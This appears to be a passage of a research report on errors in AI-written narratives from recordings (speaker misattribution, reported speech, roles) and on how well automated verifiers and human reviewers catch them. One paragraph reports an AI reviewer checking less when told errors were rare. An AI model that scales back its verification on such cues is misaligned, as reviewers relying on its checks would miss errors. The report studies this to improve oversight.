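*DIAL-SUMMER* examined summaries of conversations whose speaker labels were already correct. A language model summarized 192 written conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and annotators marked ten types of error. To illustrate speaker misattribution, the paper gives an example in which the person calls a recipe "very yummy" but the summary credits the assistant with the opinion. About 24% of the summaries credited words to the wrong speaker, put turns in the wrong order, or both. These conversations had only two speakers, so a meeting with six people would probably be harder.

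Four language models then looked for the misattributions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 72.9%, followed by GPT-5 with 70.8%. The weakest scored 58.7%, not far above chance. Kirstein and colleagues' evaluator was good at detecting wrong references in meeting summaries, but that category is broader and they used a different measure. The *DIAL-SUMMER* models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Despite the low scores, this should be the easiest of the three causes to detect, because the evidence is in the transcript.

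### "She said he agreed"

Diarization identifies who is speaking, but people often report what others said. If the manager says "She said he agreed", the recording directly supports only the claim that the manager said this. To write a more specific sentence, the system must work out who "she" and "he" are and what he agreed to. It can get all of these wrong even if the transcript and speaker labels are correct.

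If a woman tells an officer, "He said he'd kill me," the narrative should state that she reported a threat by the man. "The woman threatened to kill him" reverses the roles, and "The man threatened to kill her" omits that this is her account. The second error is easier to miss because the statement may well be true. *DIAL-SUMMER* found that 20.8% of summaries presented something a speaker had said as fact. GPT-5 detected this error fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 78.0%, but the other three models scored between 52.0% and 57.4%.

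When a speaker reports what someone else said, a checker should therefore treat who spoke, whom they were quoting and what that person supposedly said as separate claims. DER and cpWER measure only the first. If the man denies the threat later in the recording, the narrative should attribute the denial to him and keep it separate from her account.

### Roles and names

Systems often label speakers by role because roles are easier to infer. For example, someone who asks about pain and medication is probably the clinician. In Chen and colleagues' recordings, GPT-4.1 could identify a physical therapist, a patient and the patient's son from the conversation alone. It labelled another speaker an unidentified helper or family member, but Qwen3-8B labelled the same speaker "Pharmacist". A wrong role is worse than "unidentified" because a reader may give a remark about a drug much more weight if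 it is attributed to a pharmacist.

Roles also don't identify speakers when several people share one. Chen and colleagues think this is why the smaller models did badly on office meetings, where several participants might be developers. The same problem arises when three officers attend an incident. Mustafa and Husain's best system gave 27.7% of utterances the wrong role, and that figure excludes cases where it confused one officer with another. That confusion could affect whether a court finds a search lawful.

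Naming a speaker requires stronger evidence than describing one neutrally. That evidence could be an introduction, a known voice sample or confirmation from someone who was there. Without it, the narrative should use a neutral description, such as "A second officer said the car was blue", which is less convenient than a name but can be checked by a reader.

### When three words matter more than 6,000

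If software attributed the words "I'll kill you" to the wrong person in a recording as long as the inspection, the error would affect three of about 6,000 words (0.05%) and add only 0.1 percentage points to cpWER. Misattributing a three-word remark about the weather would add the same amount, although only the misattributed threat could lead to criminal charges.

Consent to a search is a similar case. An officer asks a driver and a passenger, "Can I look in the car?", and one of them answers, "Yeah, go ahead." Whether the search was lawful could depend on which man answered. Each man's lawyer would want to hear the recording only if something in the report suggested that the attribution was in doubt.

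These short replies are also among the hardest to attribute. He and colleagues note that a voice embedding from a single word can be unreliable, and people often say "yeah" while someone else is talking. Errors are therefore likely to cluster in the replies that record agreement, refusal or admission. A score averaged over all words hides this. Averaging over speakers stops the most talkative person from dominating the score, but it still treats every remark by the same person alike.

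A reviewer with limited time should check the speaker of every threat, consent, refusal, admission and promise before checking small talk. They should replay enough of the recording to hear the other voices, because they can't tell who said "yeah" from that word alone.

### A test that could decide it

A fair test would use hours-long recordings with several people in the same role, movement between rooms and frequent overlapping speech. People who were present, or who knew the voices, would establish who said what. Annotators would mark the statements where the speaker matters most, along with any reported speech, before any system is run.

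Researchers would then compare the original labels with repairs made from text alone, from text and voices, and from text, voices and video. They should count separately the lines that each repair fixes and the lines that it breaks. A system that fixes 100 lines and breaks 80 improves overall accuracy but introduces 80 new errors. The test should use real names or roles throughout, without rearranging the labels to get the best score.

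The same language model would write a narrative from each version of the transcript, and people would check every attributed claim against the recording. Other reviewers would look for speaker errors without knowing which labels the software had changed. The case for automatic repair would be strong if it left fewer false attributions in the narratives, including those involving threats and consent, and reviewers caught the remaining ones at least as often as they did without repair. If reviewers caught them less often because the repaired text read more naturally, the critics would be right that repair hides errors, even if DER had fallen.

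## Whether automated verifiers catch errors that people miss

Much of the published evidence doesn't directly test supporters' argument that an automated verifier can find false claims that a tired or hurried reviewer overlooks, because researchers measure three different things. *Agreement* is how often a verifier and people give the same verdict. *Discovery* is whether a verifier finds real errors that people overlooked. The *outcome* is how many errors remain in a narrative after people have reviewed it with the verifier's help. A verifier could often agree with people without finding any errors they missed, and it could find many such errors without improving the outcome if reviewers ignored its flags.

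### Why agreement can't settle the question

Agreement studies treat human labels as the right answers. Suppose the transcript of the inspection leaves out a "not", and two annotators who read it label "The engineer signed off the pump" as supported. A verifier that detects the "not" in the audio and rejects the claim is right, but the study counts the rejection as a false alarm. A verifier that makes the same mistake as the annotators is counted as correct. A verifier that agreed perfectly with the annotators would therefore have found no errors that they missed.

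Agreement figures from different studies are also hard to compare. Mustafa and Husain's verifier agreed with people on 96% of police events, while the verifier behind the MuRGAT scores had an F1 of about 73. Part of the gap arises because the 96% is the share of all verdicts that matched, whereas F1 covers only one kind of verdict. The police verifier's F1 on unsupported events is 92.3.

The rest of the gap doesn't show that the police verifier is better, because the tasks were different. The police verifier checked a described event, such as a handcuffing, against the footage. The other judged whether the segments a model cited fully supported a claim, which could be about a graph in a lecture. The labels may also differ in difficulty, since the MuRGAT annotators agreed on only 86.1% of judgments.

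### Errors that models found in human labels

Better evidence that models catch errors people miss comes from using them to recheck people's work. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), four language models relabelled 640 examples from four datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was consistent with another. Two of the researchers then examined every example where the models' combined answer differed from the original label.

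Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original human labels were judged wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models disagreed with a label, the label was wrong just under half the time. When they gave more than 95% probability to a different answer, it was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

This method can't count the errors that people and models share, because the researchers kept the original label wherever it matched the models' labels. The corrections were also likely to raise the models' measured accuracy, because the researchers changed only labels that differed from the models'. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93 after the corrections.

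Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, started from a dataset of summaries in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each faulty one. A language model proposed as many further errors as it could, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled as consistent, 128 contained at least one error.

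Those 128 summaries are stronger evidence than the 504 additional errors. The original annotators were writing feedback to improve the summaries, so they may not have tried to list every error in a summary they had already faulted. But they had passed the other 500 summaries, and more than a quarter of those contained errors.

The people who confirmed the new errors had seen the model's suggestions, which may have made them more likely to agree. As precautions, the researchers removed 181 examples in which they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right, and had two people review 150 examples. The two reviewers agreed on 88% of them.

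Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared models and people more directly. Both marked errors in texts, such as weather forecasts, that language models had written from data. In samples of the marks, the researchers judged 49.5% of the models' and 45.3% of the people's to be fully correct. The comparison is approximate because the models' sample also included marks from a task on spotting propaganda.

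The model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped only 24% with the human marks, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match. Scoring the models by their agreement with people would therefore have counted many correct marks as mistakes. The low overlap also suggests that using both models and people would find more errors than using either alone, although someone would have to sort through many wrong marks.

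People can also miss errors that look obvious. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 online workers to check short texts promoting hotels against the hotels' full descriptions. Each worker's batch included two attention checks. In one, a hotel in Dubai was said to have views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, while two of the language models tested passed.

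Experts from the hotel company reviewed a sample of the passages that workers had marked and found no error in slightly more than half. Such mistakes were more common with longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as false when they couldn't find it quickly. Checkers would be much more tempted to do this with a four-hour recording, though an officer who may have to testify about a report has far more at stake than these workers did.

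All four studies used written sources that people and models could search and reread. They show that models can find errors people missed in text, but they don't test whether models can also do this when the evidence is in someone's voice or on video.

### When the source is a conversation

Fox and colleagues used transcripts of medical consultations, which are closer to the recordings this report is about. They had a model propose 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes from commercial scribes and discard the less important ones. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and only 618 survived.

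Two clinicians reviewed separate samples without knowing which candidate errors had survived. The first upheld 20 of 21 surviving candidates and the second upheld all 12, so a surviving candidate was very likely to be a real error. But the first clinician also upheld all nine candidates in their sample that the models had rated important and then rejected, which suggests that a strict verifier can miss many real errors even when nearly everything it flags is correct.

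Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A study therefore has to define what counts as an error before it can show that people missed any. This makes another result that Fox and colleagues cite hard to interpret. In a company's study of its own scribe, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors in many notes, or they may have applied a more lenient standard.

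### Errors that verifiers pass

The best model that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested also missed 33% of the known errors, and about a third of the errors it reported weren't real. The models were from 2024, but the reasons for their mistakes are still informative.

The most common reason the models missed an error was that the added detail was true. In one example, an article says a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, although the article doesn't name it. To test whether the models were relying on their own knowledge, the researchers replaced such details with false ones. GPT-4o then detected 88.1% of the false details.

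An automated verifier can share an error with the language model that wrote the narrative. Suppose the writer adds a road's speed limit to a police report because it learned the limit in training. A verifier that learned the same fact may accept the claim although nobody mentioned the limit on the recording. The officer might then testify to something they never knew. If the writer and verifier use the same transcript, they also share its mistakes, however different the two models are.

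Thorat and colleagues also found that every model they tested passed 60 of the altered summaries. The errors in those 60 were mainly unsourced details, wrong inferences and slight shifts in meaning. Different models tended to give similar wrong explanations for the same altered summary.

A verifier may detect that a summary contains an error without correctly identifying the error. Claude 3 Opus flagged 67% of the altered summaries in this test, but scored only 0.49 out of 1 when it also had to explain the error correctly. Of the faulty explanations that the researchers analyzed across all the models, 45.4% attributed the error to an unrelated part of the text. A reviewer who follows such an explanation may check a correct sentence, find nothing wrong and dismiss a justified warning.

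Using several models can catch more errors than using one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a test in which several AI systems reviewed ten psychology papers containing a total of 100 planted errors. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but the systems together found 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when a reviewer receives every system's list.

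A second model adds much less if it only votes on what another has found. When Fox and colleagues added the more lenient of their two models to the stricter one, with a third to break ties, the result changed by only one percentage point. Their second model could confirm or reject candidates but couldn't propose new ones. For a narrative, it would be better for each verifier to search independently and for a person to review the combined list.

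All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions, where information had been deleted from a paper. This agrees with the evidence on clinical notes. Verifiers may miss omissions partly because of their instructions. In one prompt from Fox and colleagues' study of omissions, the judge is told to consider each thing "in the note that's worded differently from the transcript", which doesn't cover facts that the note leaves out.

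### How many flags are real

Even an accurate verifier can produce many false alarms if most claims are sound. As an illustration, suppose a narrative has 200 claims, of which 10 are unsupported. A verifier catches 96% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 4% of supported ones, the rates that the police verifier achieved on its test sample:

- Unsupported claims flagged: 10 × 0.96 = 9.6
- Supported claims flagged: 190 × 0.04 = 7.6
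- Total flags: 17.2, of which 9.6 ÷ 17.2, or about 56%, are real

In general, if b is the share of claims that are unsupported, c is the share of those that the verifier catches and f is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are real = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The same verifier looks much better or worse depending on b:

| Unsupported claims out of 200 | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
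|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (25%) | 48.0 | 6.0 | 89% |
| 27 (13.5%) | 25.9 | 6.9 | 79% |
| 10 (5%) | 9.6 | 7.6 | 56% |
| 4 (2%) | 3.8 | 7.8 | 33% |

The top row has the same mix as the police verifier's test sample, in which a quarter of the events were unsupported. That is why 89% of the verifier's rejections were right. The bottom row may be closer to medical notes. In *Beyond human ears*, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) cite error rates of about 1% to 3% for AI scribes, although they note that studies define errors differently.

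These false alarms are tolerable. If each flag takes 30 seconds to check, 17 flags take less than nine minutes, compared with 100 minutes for all 200 claims. A less accurate verifier would be harder to justify. At the rates that Hobbs and Hinson's text verifier achieved on public meetings, the narrative with 10 unsupported claims would get about 30 flags. Only 24% of those flags would mark real errors, and the verifier would miss nearly three of the 10.

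A missed error can matter far more than several false alarms. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which speech recognition transcribed "normal vascular flow" as "no vascular flow", and a patient had an unnecessary procedure as a result.

### Choosing how much to flag

A developer can usually catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, propose a way to make this choice explicit for medical summaries. A model scores how well the source supports each sentence of a summary, from 0 to 1, and their system flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold, λ. They set the threshold using a collection of documents with known errors, choosing the lowest λ for which:

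n ÷ (n + 1) × R(λ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of documents and R(λ) is the share of them that would still contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable share. If new documents resemble the ones in the collection, the formula keeps the expected share at or below α. With α set to 15%, 5.7% to 12.8% of test documents contained an unflagged unsupported sentence, depending on document type.

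The system flagged 13.7% of sentences in notes from doctor–patient conversations and caught 87.5% of the unsupported ones. Only 4.4% of sentences were unsupported, so about 28% of the flags were correct. A clinician would have to dismiss two or three false alarms for every error the system caught.

The guarantee also depends on how errors are identified. GPT-5 labelled the documents, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, scored the sentences. If both miss an error, the method treats the sentence as supported. Bedi and colleagues compared the flags with clinicians' labels for 46 documents and found that the flags covered 88% of the unsupported sentences the clinicians had identified. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out errors that the clinicians also missed.

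Reviewing possible omissions takes much more time. The system marks sentences in the source that seem important but are missing from the summary. It marked 29.3% of the source for doctor–patient conversations and 65.7%, or about 236 sentences per document, for long collections of hospital notes. Marking that much of the source hardly helps a reviewer decide where to look, and a four-hour recording could easily have the same problem.

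*PremiseCheck* (2026) shows that errors are harder to flag when they are rare. The system uses Jev, the five-cent verifier, to check factual premises in reviewers' comments on scientific papers. Only 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. In a simulation, the 5% of comments that the system found most suspicious were two to three times as likely as random comments to contain one, so about 10% to 14% of the flagged comments had an error. GPT-5.5, when asked for an overall judgment of each comment, did little better than chance at this task, even though its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked all the comments, was similar to the system's. AUROC can therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the few flags that a busy reviewer has time to read.

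### Experiments with people

Relying on a clinician to correct an AI-generated note assumes that the clinician looks for errors and is good at finding them. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use these tools, argues that the published evidence supports neither assumption. Studies of AI scribes mostly measure how much time and effort the scribes save.

There is some evidence that human review works. *For the record*, an overview of research on AI-generated clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written draft. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the paper.

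Bedi and colleagues tested whether flags help with this. In a preliminary study, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of medical summaries, some with flags and some without:

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that clinicians detected themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that clinicians detected or the system flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The reviews with flags took no longer. The paper emphasizes the 79.0%, but nearly a fifth of all omissions are included in that figure only because the system flagged them, and the clinicians didn't detect them themselves. A flag improves a note only if someone acts on it, so the 60.3% that the clinicians did detect is the safer estimate of the benefit. The increase from 50.4% wasn't statistically significant, and a study of three clinicians can't show how others would respond.

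Links to evidence also seem to help people write more accurate text. In *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), 15 students had ten minutes to examine the evidence for an AI-generated claim about research, then rewrote the claim from memory. In one condition, the paper's tool showed linked excerpts from the cited papers, sorted by whether they supported or contradicted the claim. In the other, the students could question a chatbot about the same papers. An expert who didn't know which tool they had used rated the rewritten claims for faithfulness to the evidence. The average was 4.00 with the linked excerpts and 2.87 with the chatbot.

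The students weren't looking for known errors, so the result doesn't show how many more errors they would catch. Their sources were papers, which people can skim much faster than recordings. Still, the result fits earlier experiments by Slobodkin and colleagues and by Guan, in which people checked claims faster when citations were short.

The evidence on access to the recording is less direct. The experiment in which body-camera footage protected people's memories from false police reports didn't measure how many errors they removed, and the study of 92 senior officers included no known errors for them to find. Neither study shows how many false claims an officer would catch by replaying the footage.

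### What flags do to attention

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), it can lead people to accept the software's errors or overlook problems the software missed. For someone reviewing a narrative, the main danger is probably assuming that an unflagged claim has been checked.

The invented inspection shows how this could happen. The transcript check flags claim 2 (the misattributed remark) and claim 3 (the true claim about the valve), but passes claim 1 (the false sign-off). An engineer who read only the flagged claims would correct the misattribution, spend time on a false alarm and miss the false sign-off, which they were best placed to catch.

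Whether flags help overall depends on how much attention they take from everything else. Let c be the share of errors that the verifier flags, p the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects, and q the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still catches. Then:

share of errors corrected = c × p + (1 − c) × q

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. With a verifier's flags, the reviewer corrects 90% of the flagged errors but catches only 40% of the others.

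| Share of errors that the verifier flags | Share corrected with flags | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 88% | +28 points |
| 70% | 75% | +15 points |
| 40% | 60% | None |
| 30% | 55% | −5 points |

A good verifier easily makes up for some loss of human attention, but a poor one can make the final text worse. This could happen with omissions, since even the fact-listing methods that Fox and colleagues tested failed to flag most of the notes that had an omission. The calculation also weights all errors equally, but a verifier might catch many minor errors while distracting people from a serious one.

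*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related effect on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts containing figures from companies' financial statements, and could look up one line of a statement at a time. About 30% of the drafts had errors. When the researchers told the model that only 3% did, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The paper notes that this is not direct evidence about people, but it would be surprising if people didn't also check less when they expected fewer errors. A verifier that rarely flags anything could likewise lead reviewers to expect few errors.

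There is little evidence on people, and it is mixed. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians detected slightly more omissions themselves when they had flags, which is some evidence that flags don't greatly reduce attention. In the study of linked evidence, all 15 students filtered the excerpts for direct support for the claim, but only seven filtered for direct contradictions, even though these were one click away.

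It would be sensible to have reviewers read the narrative and mark any doubts before the flags appear, so that an officer or clinician who was present uses their own memory first. The flags would still catch some of what they missed, although reviewing in two stages would take longer. Interfaces could also show which claims a verifier had checked against the audio, which it had checked only against the transcript and which it couldn't check at all, because all three look equally safe when none is flagged. Topaz and colleagues recommend training clinicians to audit AI-generated notes, including how to recognize common types of error. Training for people who use verifiers should cover the errors that verifiers usually miss as well as the ones they flag.

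### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The best test would use the same long recordings and narratives in three conditions: people alone, a verifier alone, and people with the verifier. Researchers would plant known errors in the narratives before anyone checked them, so that the right answers didn't depend on human labels or a model's verdicts. The errors should include a lost negation, a remark credited to the wrong person, a detail nobody mentioned, a misdescribed event from the video, and the omission of an important fact.

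Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the narratives should also keep the language model's own errors. A separate panel with full access to the recording would judge whether each error reported by a person or a verifier was real, without knowing who had reported it. Because the panel would judge only reported errors, the planted ones would still be needed to measure how many both the people and the verifier missed.

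Errors should be about as rare as they are in practice, because a reviewer who finds five mistakes on the first page will probably read the second more carefully. The reviewers should be the kinds of people who do this work, including some who were present at the recorded event and some supervisors who weren't. All of them should be able to play the recording. Half could also have links from each claim to the relevant time span, which would separate the effect of links from that of flags.

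To test whether flags make reviewers less attentive to unflagged errors, researchers could hide some of the verifier's correct flags at random and compare how often reviewers catch those errors with how often people working alone catch them. If people working alone caught 60% and reviewers who saw the remaining flags caught 40%, the flags would be reducing attention to unflagged errors. This effect would be difficult to measure without hiding flags, because a good verifier would leave too few unflagged errors to study.

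The number of reviews needed is manageable. Distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 75%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, would take about 150 errors in each condition involving people, or 30 reviews per condition if each narrative contains five errors. The real number should be higher, because one careless reviewer can miss all five errors in a narrative. Comparing reviewers with and without links would also need larger groups.

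The researchers should report the share of errors caught, the time taken, and how many true claims the reviewers deleted or changed. For each type of error, they should also list the errors that only the people caught and those that only the verifier caught. If the verifier alone caught errors that people missed, but people using the verifier did no better than people alone, the problem would be how the flags were presented or used. If people using the verifier caught more errors than either did alone, without removing more true claims, there would be a strong case for using both. If the verifier alone did as well as the combination, human review would add little to error detection, and the reason to keep it would be that someone has to answer for the text.
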